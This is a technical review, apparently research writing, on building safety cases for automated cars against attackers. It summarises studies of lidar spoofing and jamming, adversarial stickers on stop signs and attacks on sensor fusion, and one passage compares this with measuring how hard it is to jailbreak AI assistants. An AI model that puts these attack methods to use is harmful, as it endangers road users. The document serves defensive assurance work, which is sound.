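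They repeated the test with a lidar that marks its pulses, using an attack designed to overcome the marks. At 60 km/h the software missed the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 metres. Between 30 and 20 metres the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack, so the figure is not evidence that the attack worked at that range. The marks seem to make an attack harder without preventing it.

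A separate test used a vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. With no attack, it stopped seven metres before an inflatable model of a large car. With the laser on, it failed to detect the model and drove into it. When the team instead added a false wall to the lidar data, the vehicle stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack lasted. Both of the invented car's hazards have therefore occurred in a test.

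The team did not test automated driving at high speed. The limits of the test site kept the self-driving tests to 5 km/h for the hidden obstacle and 15 km/h for the false wall. The vehicle detected obstacles with a single lidar, so the tests do not show whether a car that also used radar and cameras would have stopped. Sato and colleagues think adding those sensors helps but is far from sufficient, since researchers have found ways to deceive them too. They describe their equipment as costly, which would lower the attack's feasibility rating, but they see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar in automated cars.

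The two studies support different decisions in a TARA. The makers should test the sticker attack on their own cars, because its results ranged from complete failure to complete success across models. They should assume that the laser attack can blind the lidar at city speeds, and focus on how the car responds. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, which is also the first step of the makers' two-step braking rule.

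### Newer attacks on the car's position

*SoK* (2025), a systematic review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, traces each attack through to its effect on driving and records the conditions it needs. A laser that hides an object leads to a collision only if, among other things, the lidar dominates the fusion of sensor data and the attack continues with little interruption. The lidar does dominate when the invented car approaches a stationary lorry, because the car's software largely discounts the radar in that case. The review also describes spoofing that only delays the lidar's detections, which a TARA would class as a loss of availability rather than integrity.

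Other attacks in the review mislead the car about its own position instead of about obstacles, so that it drifts or leaves the road. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated this on a robot travelling a long distance, by disturbing how it matched lidar readings to its surroundings to find its position. The paper introduces a score for how vulnerable such matching is, which makers could use to find weak places on their routes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a version that does not depend on the environment, so the attacker's choice of location would matter less.

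This weakens the automated car's fallback against an attacker who jams or falsifies the satellite signal, which was to match lidar readings to a stored map. That defence looked independent. If analysts listed false satellite messages as a threat in the TARA but treated lidar readings as trustworthy, they would accept the map as a sound control. Under the wider reading, they would also have to consider an attacker who falsifies the satellite signal and aims a laser at the lidar on the same stretch of road.

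## Do sensor spoofing and adversarial inputs fit the argument patterns?

If the automated car's makers adopt the wider reading of ISO/SAE 21434, their threat list includes both the roadside laser and the altered stop sign, and they have to argue that the car is acceptably safe from each. The basic attack pattern structures this argument, from the top goal down to the evidence for each control.

Every node in the two versions below is marked "Now", "Limited" or "Unsupported". "Now" means the makers could support the node today with known methods or, for a context node, write it down exactly. "Limited" means the support holds only under a restriction, which the argument has to state. "Unsupported" means nobody has adequate evidence.

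### The laser argument

A lidar measures distance by timing its returning pulses, so light from elsewhere can spoil a reading in only three ways. It can make the lidar report a point where nothing stands, miss a real one, or report a point at the wrong distance. The makers can therefore list these effects instead of attack techniques, and the list will still be correct when attackers have better lasers.

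| Node | Filled in for the laser | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The car is acceptably safe from laser pulses aimed at its lidar. | Limited |
| Attacker context | An outsider who can send pulses of any timing and strength and knows how the lidar checks its echoes, but cannot predict the random values it uses | Now |
| Attacker assumption | Nobody more capable will attack, such as somebody who relays the lidar's own pulses or also attacks the radar or the camera. | Unsupported |
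| List context | False points, missing points, points at the wrong distance | Now |
| Strategy | Argument over each of the three effects | Now |
| Completeness goal | The three effects cover everything that pulses can do to a distance reading. | Now |
| Completeness evidence | Analysis of how the lidar turns light into a distance | Now |
| Threat goal | The risk of harm from false points is acceptably low. | Limited |
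| Control goal | The lidar rejects pulses that it did not send, even when the attacker imitates them. | Limited |
| Control evidence | Laboratory test of a lidar with random pulse pairs | Limited |
| Control goal | The car only slows gently until a second sensor confirms the obstacle. | Now |
| Control evidence | Test runs with false points added to the lidar data | Now |
| Goal | Cars that stop because of false points do not block emergency vehicles. | Unsupported |
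| Threat goal | The risk of harm from missing points is acceptably low. | Limited |
| Control goal | The lidar recovers real echoes from under the attacker's pulses. | Limited |
| Control evidence | Road test of software that separates the two | Limited |
| Control goal | The car slows when the radar or the camera reports an obstacle that the lidar misses. | Limited |
| Control evidence | Test runs with an obstacle's points removed from the lidar data | Now |
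| Threat goal | The risk of harm from points at the wrong distance is acceptably low. | Limited |
| Control goal | The car slows when the lidar and the radar disagree about a distance. | Limited |
| Control evidence | Test runs with an obstacle's points moved | Now |

The pattern mostly fits. Only two nodes are unsupported, and most of the limits are ones that the makers can state and test.

The signal check is the newest part. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip for a lidar that sends pulses in pairs. For each pair, the lidar picks a random gap between the pulses and a random ratio of their strengths. It accepts an echo only if both values are close to the ones it chose. Both pulses hit the same object and lose the same share of their strength, so the measured ratio stays the same unless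 the receiver is saturated. Some commercial lidars already vary the gap but not the ratio. A flood of hostile pulses can contain a pair with the right gap by chance.

Nonaka and colleagues also describe the attacker they assume, and the context node in the table follows that description. They tested a prototype with a pedestrian 40 metres away. Under attack, 73% of measurements succeeded with the check, and none did without it.

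This result has considerable limits. The team scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the check afterwards to the recorded data, so the chip has not yet run the check live. They worked indoors and tried only one attack, not the one Sato's team had designed to overcome marked pulses. The control goal covers an attacker who tries to imitate the lidar's pulses, so the test supports only part of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the receiver can distinguish 20 ratios and that a flood contains ten pairs with the right gap and random strengths. The chance that at least one pair also has the right ratio is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

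The attacker assumption is even weaker. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require further defences, and they cite early experiments in which researchers relayed or replayed pulses. The makers therefore know of an attack that their assumption excludes. They should move that attack into the attacker context and look for a control, because an assessor is likely to reject the assumption as it stands.

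False points and missing points need separate goals because the same control works differently against each. According to *D-SLAMSpoof*, randomising a lidar's pulses is an effective defence against injected points. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that the protections built into current lidars are not sufficient against jamming that hides real objects.

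Yoshida's team tries to recover the hidden echo. A lidar normally records how the light at each receiver rises and falls, picks the strongest peak and discards the rest. The real echo is often still in the discarded part. Many lidars use several receivers at once, and the attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so every receiver records the same pulses from the attacker. Real echoes differ from one receiver to the next because each laser beam hits a different spot. Subtracting the average of the receivers recovered less than half of the points in simulated attacks. The team therefore trained a neural network on simulated attacks to mark the attacker's pulses, and then picked the strongest remaining peak.

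They tested the network with a lidar they had developed with a large supplier. The network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h. They could not replay the driving scenes without the attack, so they could not tell how many of the other 27% the lidar would have missed anyway.

Both studies report 73%, but Nonaka's figure is the share of measurements that survived, and Yoshida's is the share of hidden vehicles that the software found again. If a pedestrian normally returns 20 points and the losses are spread evenly, about 15 points remain, which may be enough to detect a person. If the losses are concentrated in one area, the pedestrian can disappear from the data while the overall share is still 73%. The threat goal is about obstacles, so makers who cite a share of points also have to show how many points their software needs to detect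 one.

The cross-check between sensors is easier to support. One test with an obstacle's points deleted from the lidar data covers every technique that has this effect, including those not yet invented. The argument holds only if the laser affects no sensor but the lidar, and the radar or the camera detects the obstacle in time.

Using the recovery software adds a new difficulty because it is a trained network, and an attacker could look for pulses that it mistakes for echoes. The software relies on the physical fact that outside light reaches all receivers alike. That would still hold, but the test results would cover only the attack that the team tried. Test results for the altered sign have the same limit, and there is no physical fact to support the argument.

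### The altered-sign argument

Listing effects also works for the sign, because the classifier has a limited set of possible answers.

| Node | Filled in for the sign | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The car is acceptably safe from altered road signs. | Unsupported |
| Attacker context | An expert who owns a car with the same software, and anybody who can print a sticker and put it on a sign | Now |
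| Attacker assumption | Nobody has a more effective sticker than the ones that the testers tried. | Unsupported |
| List context | A real sign missed, a real sign read as another, a sign seen where none stands | Now |
| Strategy | Argument over each of the three effects | Now |
| Completeness goal | The three effects cover every way to be wrong about a sign. | Now |
| Completeness evidence | List of the classifier's possible answers | Now |
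| Threat goal | The risk of harm from a missed or misread stop sign is acceptably low. | Unsupported |
| Control goal | The classifier recognises a stop sign whatever somebody sticks on it. | Unsupported |
| Control evidence | Tests with stickers that the testers found or designed | Limited |
| Control goal | The car stops at every stop sign on its stored map, whatever the classifier reports. | Limited |
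| Control evidence | Test runs in which the makers replace the classifier's answer with a wrong one | Now |
| Goal | The car stops at an altered temporary stop sign that is not on the map. | Unsupported |
| Threat goal | The risk of harm from a false sign is acceptably low. | Limited |
| Control goal | A sign that is not on the map can slow the car but never speed it up. | Now |
| Control evidence | Test runs with false signs | Now |

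The difficulty is now in the control goal for the classifier rather than in the list. The lidar's signal check relies on hostile pulses coming from outside and not carrying the lidar's random values. Nobody knows of a similar property that all harmful stickers share and harmless marks lack. The makers would therefore have to argue about the stickers one by one, and there are too many to list. A sticker with only 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 40 million billion years.

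Engineers also cannot repair a classifier the way they repair a flaw in message checking. When a penetration test shows that forged messages get through, they can add the missing check and show that the same kind of message now fails. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Adelard, 2021) notes that engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the part of a trained model that meets it. The makers can retrain the classifier with pictures of the sticker, but this produces a new classifier, so they would have to repeat the earlier tests. Showing that the new classifier resists this sticker would not show that it resists a slightly different one.

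Test results also support weaker conclusions about attacks than about accidental damage. Suppose the makers photograph 300 dirty signs chosen at random and the classifier reads them all correctly. They can be about 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1% of such signs, because a 1% error rate would produce at least one error in 300 signs 95% of the time. If 300 stickers fail to fool it, the makers cannot put a similar limit on the chance that the next one will, because an attacker does not choose stickers at random. In the tests on production cars, most stickers had no effect, but two worked every time on one model.

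Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers build a system to a specification and can find its hazards systematically, but developers discover much of what a trained model does only after training it. Lee's team therefore wants developers to update safety cases as they discover new behaviour. The sign argument also needs updating, because every newly published sticker attack can change the mark on a node.

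The map gives the makers their best support because it does not depend on the classifier being right. They can test it by feeding the car wrong classifications, just as they test the lidar cross-check by deleting points. The claim holds only if the map is up to date, the car knows where it is, and the sign is permanent. Temporary stop signs remain unsupported, so the makers could either find another control or keep the cars away from roadworks. If they keep the cars away, they can write that restriction into the context and narrow the top goal to permanent signs, which would raise the goal's mark to "limited".

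### Measuring the attacker's effort instead

Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem with users who word requests to get around refusals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. An inability case argues that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm, and a control case relies on measures that prevent the harm. Under this distinction, the car's makers would need a control case, since they cannot claim that the classifier is unable to misread a sign.

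Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out a control case for a hypothetical developer. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not pose more than a stated level of risk. The developer does not try to list every wording that could defeat the safeguards, and instead measures how hard it is to find one:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what real attackers would want.
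2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long each tester takes.
3. A model combines these times with estimates of how much effort real attackers would spend, and gives a level of risk.
4. Testing continues after release. The developer has a deadline, one month in the example, to correct the system once the estimated risk is rising towards the limit.

The argument also depends on the testers being more competent on average than the attackers, who in this case are novices with less than $30,000. If the tests put an upper bound on the risk one month ahead, and the developer always corrects problems within a month, the risk stays below the limit.

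The automated car's makers could replace the unsupported classifier goal with a goal of this kind. Suppose six testers each get a copy of the classifier and 30 working days. Four find a working sticker, after 6, 9, 14 and 22 days, and two find none. The makers could then claim that a skilled person needs about a week to find one. Averaging the successful times, which gives nearly 13 days, would be a mistake because everybody else can print a pattern once the fastest person publishes it.

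Copied attacks are a problem for AI assistants too, but their developers have more ways to deal with them. In the example case, the developer sees every request, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of new methods and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. The car's makers never see the person with the sticker. They can pay for reports and collect near misses from the fleet, but a new classifier needs a safety review, so a correction would take much longer than a day. Until the classifier is ready, the operations centre could restrict the cars to junctions on the map. The deadline claim would then be about how soon the restriction takes effect, and the makers can rehearse imposing it.

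The example also subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. For the car, the equivalent is the risk that somebody removes a stop sign, which already endangers human drivers. A sticker is worse in one respect, because people still see a stop sign and have no reason to report a problem. The comparison might help the makers decide what risk is acceptable, but it would not make the classifier safer. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and do not test whether measured effort predicts real misuse, so their example shows how to structure the argument but not whether it works.

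### Guards around a classifier

Adelard's team wrote the 2021 templates for the British defence research organisation Dstl and accepted that nobody can yet fully assure a trained sensor. Their template surrounds the sensor with simpler guards that detect trouble and trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down. The argument then depends mostly on these guards, which come in three types.

| Guard | What it checks | Likely result with the sticker |
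|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions differ from those in training, such as fog or darkness | The street looks ordinary, and the sticker may be too small a difference. |
| Health | Whether the answer stays the same when software makes small changes to the picture | A sticker that works from many distances and angles may give the same wrong answer each time. |
| Behaviour | Whether the answer is within permitted limits | A speed limit sign is a permitted answer. |

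The right-hand column is a judgement, not a test result, and an environment guard might catch some stickers. Adelard's team acknowledges that a small change in the input can produce a wrong answer within the permitted limits, which the monitor may miss. They also warn that an attacker could design an input that pushes a guard's confidence value out of range and forces the system into a degraded state. A more sensitive guard would therefore catch more stickers but also make it easier for an attacker to stop the car.

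If a single guarded sensor is not good enough, the team suggests comparing several sensors with a model of the surroundings. It calculates that a majority of five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, is right 99.1% of the time. This supports using the stored map as a second source for signs, provided that its errors are independent of the camera's.

The templates in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* do not cover attackers. The paper lists "Adversarial/threat model not defined or appropriate" as a possible objection to an argument but leaves the answer out of scope. For the interaction between safety and security, it refers readers to PAS 11281, whose 2018 edition gives advice on attackers but no argument about a classifier.

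### Where the claims belong

The makers also have to decide where in the safety case to put the two arguments. If they use the security branch, the arguments will state the attacker explicitly and people with experience of attacks will do the testing. This suits the lidar's signal check, which resembles message authentication, but it is a poor fit for the sign because a security team looking for compromised assets would find none, and the main control, the map, belongs to the safety team. The security team might mark the threat as closed because nobody broke into the car.

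Published arguments about trained components more often put robustness in the component's own branch. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for the object-detection neural network in an automated parking system, whose safety case requires engineers to verify the network's correctness, verifiability and robustness. The advantage of this placement is that the people who train the classifier also have to defend it.

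But this branch of the argument can easily leave out the attacker. Adelard's template for a trained sensor deals with an unstable algorithm by testing it with small changes, such as added noise, and by combining several models. A sticker differs from noise because somebody has chosen it to cause an error. Adelard's team also judged that proofs of resistance to small changes add little confidence, since in practice such changes pose very little risk to an autonomous vehicle. That judgement is about changes that occur by chance, and an attacker makes harmful changes more likely. Average accuracy can also hide the effect of attacks. If a test set has 10,000 signs, ten of them with stickers, and the classifier misreads only those ten, its accuracy is 99.9%.

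A joint branch avoids these problems by starting from the hazard. The makers could place it under the existing goal that the risk of failing to stop is acceptably low. It would claim that the car stops when it should even if a sensor or the classifier is wrong, whether by accident or because of an attack. Bloomfield and colleagues took a similar approach in their guidance for the University of York, which includes a hazard analysis of the experimental golf cart. A team of safety and security experts examined the data flowing into and out of the trained components. One entry lists a hardware fault and a malicious act as possible contributors to the same hazard. The analysis also counted too many emergency stops as a hazard, which a security team concerned only with keeping intruders out could have missed.

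The guidance does not include a safety argument. The team applied the fourth step of a seven-step risk assessment and recommended, among other things, that companies gain experience in developing a security-informed safety case. They found that attacks on the trained components were credible if somebody could modify those components' inputs or outputs. An altered sign modifies what the camera sees, but it would pass the camera checks the team recommended.

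In a joint branch, each team can easily assume that the other is looking after it, and test results for dirt and for stickers can end up in one figure. More people also read it, so details of working stickers could leak. Dividing the evidence among named teams would reduce these risks.

| Evidence in the joint branch | Who supplies it | For the laser | For the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do, and with how much effort | Security team | Tests by people who try to defeat the signal check | Time that testers need to find a working sticker |
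| How well the component works | Lidar supplier or classifier team | Share of obstacles detected, with and without an attack | Separate error rates for clean, dirty and stickered signs |
| What the car does when the component is wrong | Safety team | Test runs with points added, removed or moved | Test runs with wrong answers from the classifier |

The safety team's test runs with wrong answers stay valid longest because they don't depend on which sticker caused the error. When somebody publishes a new sticker, the security team's estimate of the effort goes out of date and the classifier team has to test again. Makers with a limited budget should therefore start with the safety team's runs. They should keep the details of working stickers in a security module that the joint branch cites through an away goal.

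## What do the patterns leave unproved against an attacker?

The automated car's makers can support many nodes of their laser and sign arguments today, but some of that support depends on premises borrowed from accident analysis: separate sensors fail independently, engineers can estimate how often a cause occurs, a careful search finds nearly all the causes, and the evidence is genuine. These premises are reasonable when nobody is trying to defeat them. The diagram still looks complete if an attacker makes one false.

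### Two sensors and one attacker

Suppose, using invented figures, that the lidar and the camera each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. Then suppose someone attacks one encounter in 100,000 and half of these attacks blind both sensors. Those attacks cause a double miss once in 200,000 encounters, which is 500 times the rate the makers calculated. The other half, which blind only one sensor, cause a double miss about once in 2 billion encounters.

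Better sensors barely change the result. If each missed only one obstacle in 100,000, accidental double misses would become a hundred times rarer, but the total rate of double misses would still be about 5 in a million. A third sensor helps only if it keeps working during the attacks that blind the other two. If it does so in nine out of ten of them, the total falls to about 5 in 10 million.

BSI's PAS 11281 (2018 edition) warns that the independence of redundant components is "no longer guaranteed" when all of them are open to attack. The makers of a system with redundant sensors therefore need to know what share of attacks defeats all the sensors at once.

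Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the view that sensor fusion is a general defence. Many researchers had held this view because earlier attacks targeted only the camera or only the lidar, so the other sensor could correct the error. Cao's team altered the shape of ordinary objects, which affects both the camera's picture and the lidar's points, whereas a sticker changes only an object's colours and hardly affects a lidar. They tested the objects against Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

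| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cube on a real road, lidar only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature traffic cone, camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drive towards a cone at 30 km/h | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In the simulated drives, both the camera and lidar software missed the cone in every frame, so the fusion step had no detections of it to combine. But the team assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the perception software and did not test the whole attack on a real car. Apollo combined the sensors' results with fixed rules, so the tests do not cover fusion by a trained network.

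The invented car's braking rule depends on the recorded assumption that an attacker can fool or blind only one sensor at a time. The altered cone is a reason to revisit that assumption. The car also has a radar, and if the radar reported the cone, the car would at least slow gently. Cao and colleagues think adding radar may make the attack harder but cannot rule it out, since an object's shape affects radar readings too.

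An attacker may not need to fool both the lidar and the camera. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey, describes a 2022 experiment in which Hallyburton and colleagues spoofed only the lidar and deceived all eight perception algorithms they tried, some of which also used a camera. The 2025 review *SoK* explains that the attack made the lidar dominate the fused result.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, studied the same kind of dominance in five algorithms that combine camera and radar data. They disturbed one sensor's data at a time in recorded drives, in eight ways for the camera and three for the radar. Moderate camera disturbances severely reduced performance, while the radar disturbances had smaller effects. The team attributes the difference to the algorithms' heavy reliance on detailed camera data and their filtering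 of sparse radar data. Counting sensors therefore overstates the protection when the software relies mostly on one of them. The results come from simulation, and three of the camera disturbances were ordinary blurring, such as a dirty lens might cause, so the study doesn't show what an attack designed for a particular algorithm could do.

Two sensors can also agree on something false. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a false car or pedestrian at matching positions in the camera image and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes. The detection software accepted the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). Measuring how much the matching image contributed would require a comparison with false lidar points alone. They simulated the sensors' output and built no attack equipment. A real attacker would have to keep two signals aligned in space and time while the car moved. The result concerns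 braking without cause, not failing to stop.

There are too few experiments to replace the invented "half" with a measured figure. In *SoK*, a 2026 review by Khan, Hasan and Islam, only 7 of 48 studies covered attacks on fused perception, and some of those 7 attacked a single sensor.

Fusion does stop some attacks. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, cites a study in which the camera corrected a general attack on the lidar, although the researchers then designed false lidar points specifically to attack the fused system. The 2025 *SoK* adds that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, because the error has to persist through the rest of the car's software. It is also hard to make modern lidars report a false object within 5 metres. But the later software can make an error worse. If a false vehicle appears further away and seems to move, the software may predict a collision and make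 the car brake hard.

Another defence is to check whether the sensors disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), on mirrors that mislead lidars, proposes a monitor that compares the lidar's detections with those of the cameras or radar. It is hard to tell an attack from a harmless difference, such as a reflective road sign that a camera detects easily but that returns few lidar points. The invented car's two-step braking rule avoids this problem because the car slows whatever the reason for the disagreement. Neither the monitor nor the rule helps if all the sensors miss the same object or detect the same false one.

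The makers can still multiply the miss rates for accidental failures if they have evidence that those failures are independent. For attacks, they need a separate goal supported by tests in which people try to defeat all the sensors together.

### A frequency that nobody can measure

The 500-fold increase depends on the invented figure of one attacked encounter in 100,000. The table shows how the total changes with that figure, assuming half the attacks still blind both sensors.

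| Encounters attacked | Double misses in 100 million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.05 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 501 |

Depending on the row, attacks either add little to the risk or account for nearly all of it, and the makers have no reliable way to choose a row. Their fleet's record would help only a little. After 150 million encounters without an attack, they could be 95% confident that attacks affect fewer than one encounter in 50 million, the rate at which attacks and accidents cause equal numbers of double misses. That conclusion assumes that next year will resemble last year, which could stop being true as soon as somebody publishes a method of attack.

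In Annex A of its 2018 code, BSI addresses this problem by suggesting that engineers could design a system to withstand attackers up to a stated capability level. The levels come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and run from 1 to 5.

| Level | Example | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, "formidable" | Hostile state | Spend several person-years, develop new attacks and cultivate insiders over a long period |
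| 4, "significant" | Well-organised criminal or terrorist group | Spend several person-weeks, use any publicly available tool and influence insiders for a specific attack |
| Lower levels | Skilled lone hacker, novice hacker | Use fewer resources and less skill |

Unlike the A to E scale from the railway and nuclear studies, this one gives the time an attacker can spend, so the makers can compare it with the time they spent testing. One tester who works for ten days spends two person-weeks, which is weak evidence that the car withstands a level 4 attacker, who can spend several.

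BSI suggests that the makers might estimate in numbers the risk from attackers up to the chosen level. They might treat stronger attacks as infeasible to prevent and rely on resilience and incident management to keep people safe.

This gives testers a definite target, but it does not give the safety case a frequency. "Withstands attackers up to level 3" cannot be added to the failure rate of a brake valve and compared with a limit on total risk. BSI also doesn't say which level a carmaker should choose. If a carmaker chooses level 3 because its tests reached level 3, the choice depends more on its test budget than on the danger from attackers.

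The level of capability an attack requires can also fall, as when someone publishes a sticker pattern. BSI therefore recommends updating the estimates when, for example, somebody releases a tool that lets less capable attackers do what only experts could do before.

A capability level could determine how hard the testers should try, much as ISO 26262 sets the rigour of development for software mistakes instead of relying on their frequency. This is a good way to decide how much testing to do, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because an attacker may look for the conditions that trigger a remaining mistake, which would otherwise arise only by accident. The makers could at least set the required level before testing and make it higher for hazards that can kill.

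### What a second search can show

A claim that the car is safe from the listed threats doesn't cover threats missing from the list. According to BSI, most risk assessment methods fail to recognise how uncertain analysts are that they have found every attack. The McMaster completeness pattern addresses this with a further search by independent experts.

Biologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and the same method can estimate how many threats such a search missed. Suppose one team finds 40 threats and a second team finds 30, including 24 of the first team's. The second team found 60% of the first team's threats. If it also found 60% of all threats, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two teams together found 46, so about four are missing. If the lists share only 12 threats, the estimate is 100, of which the teams found 58.

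A small overlap is therefore a clear warning that the list is incomplete. A large overlap is weaker evidence that it is complete, because the calculation assumes that the searches were independent and all threats are equally easy to find. If both teams start from the same diagram and neither thinks of the street as an input, the sticker does not affect the estimate.

The 2025 *SoK* illustrates what independent work achieves in practice. For each attack in 121 selected papers, two experts separately charted how the error would spread through a vehicle, then compared their charts and settled the differences. Fifteen other researchers gave feedback. This procedure finds mistakes in the analysis of known attacks, but it does not search for unknown ones. The team looked for those by examining paths between components that no published attack had used. They reported 12 overlooked attack routes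 and supported several with experiments. Nobody knows how many more remain, even though the field is heavily studied.

The 2026 *SoK* lists 20 attack methods from the 48 papers it reviews. Khan, Islam and Hasan do not claim that the list is complete, and they expect more methods to appear. They found little work on attacks against radar and none on attacks that degrade a sensor gradually. A carmaker that takes its threat list from published research will have the same gaps.

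A safety case can cover attacks more completely by listing their effects instead of their techniques, as the laser argument does. If each of the car's three sensors can be right, report a false object, miss a real one or put one in the wrong place, there are 4³ = 64 combinations. One of them is normal operation, and the makers can test the other 63 in simulation. But the list covers only single moments. If the combination can change every second, a ten-second approach to a junction has 64¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. The false vehicle that seems to move causes harm through such a sequence.

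BSI advises allowing for what the list has missed by monitoring how well the protections perform, adapting to new threats and choosing an architecture that engineers can update. The completeness goal then also needs evidence from after the car's release, such as how quickly the makers have recognised and responded to new attacks.

### Altered evidence and published arguments

Honest mistakes in a safety case rarely fall where they do the most damage. Suppose 200 test reports support the car's case and one of them reveals a serious weakness. A filing error that loses one report at random has a 1 in 200 chance of losing that one, but someone who wants to hide the weakness will remove that report deliberately.

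Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the case to claim explicitly that its evidence is trustworthy. BSI asks organisations to assess every tool used in development and assurance as a possible route for an attack. Its examples include email, web browsers, issue trackers, document tracking systems, compilers and test tools. An intruder in the issue tracker could close a defect report before anyone fixed the fault, and the safety case would then cite a record showing no open defects.

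A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a report since its author signed it, but not that the author was honest or the test equipment was sound. Assessors could repeat some of the tests, but if they choose 20 of 200 tests at random, they have only a 10% chance of repeating the one behind a particular false report. They would do better to choose the tests on which the most important goals depend, and to use different tools from the makers. The assessors' tools might be compromised too. Checking has to stop somewhere, and the makers can record that point as an assumption, for instance that nobody has corrupted both sets of tools.

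Publishing the argument creates another problem, because GSN makes gaps easy to see for attackers as well as assessors. The filled-in sign argument shows that the car might not stop at an altered temporary stop sign and that the stored map is the main protection elsewhere, so anybody who reads it knows to look for roadworks.

BSI advises protecting details of unpatched weaknesses and of attacks, including unsuccessful ones. It also recommends giving customers enough design and assurance information to judge a product's security, under a non-disclosure agreement if necessary, and deciding in advance when to share designs and source code. Makers still have to work out how much information is enough.

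Secrecy also protects less than it appears to. An attacker can buy or rent a car and study it, and Cao's team published their code and data. For each control, the makers can ask whether the claim would still be true if the attacker had read the whole argument. Message authentication passes this test because its strength depends on a secret key, and the lidar's random pulse values pass for a similar reason. The software also gives little weight to radar echoes from stationary objects. This fails the test, because an attacker who knows about it knows which obstacles are best to hide. The makers should repair this weakness, since leaving it out of the published case would only delay its discovery.

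### One attack on every car

The calculations so far treat each encounter as separate, but in a fleet that runs the same software, an attack that works on one car is likely to work on the others.

Suppose each of 2,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of driving through a stop sign because dirt has fooled its camera. That averages 73 such events a year. If the events are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about 2 in 100 trillion. A sticker that fools the cars' shared software could cause all 73 in one morning if a few people put up copies at busy junctions. The yearly average would be the same, but hospitals, police and the operations centre would have to deal with a year's accidents in a few hours. The ASIL would be the same in both cases because it rates a hazard for one car in one kind of situation.

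BSI warns that a shared weakness can cause hazardous situations in a whole class of systems. It recommends managing risks to society, such as a widespread failure that reduces the capacity of the road network, but doesn't explain how to rate those risks.

Running different software on different cars, in line with Bloomfield and colleagues' advice on nuclear devices, would limit the damage only to the extent that attacks did not carry over from one program to another. The objects that Cao's team made for one fusion algorithm also deceived others about 75% of the time on average. If half the fleet ran each of two classifiers and a sticker made for one carried over to the other at that rate, it would be expected to fool 50% + 0.75 × 50% = 87.5% of the cars it would have fooled in a uniform fleet. The sticker tests on production cars suggest that attacks often carry over much less well. Either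 way, the makers would have to test and patch two classifiers instead of one.

A quick response limits the damage whatever software the cars run. If 40 of the cars pass an altered sign every hour and the operations centre takes two hours to close the junction to the fleet, 80 cars meet the sign. If the centre takes 15 minutes, only ten do. The basic attack pattern has no node for the number of cars affected, so the makers could add a goal such as "No more than {number} cars meet an attack before the operations centre restricts the fleet". Timed rehearsals would support this goal if they covered both noticing the attack and issuing the restriction.

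BSI points out that attackers can target recovery measures too. An attacker who learned what prompts the operations centre to withdraw the cars could stage a few near misses and take the whole fleet off the road. The centre should therefore be able to close a single junction or route, so that a false alarm diverts passengers instead of stopping the service.
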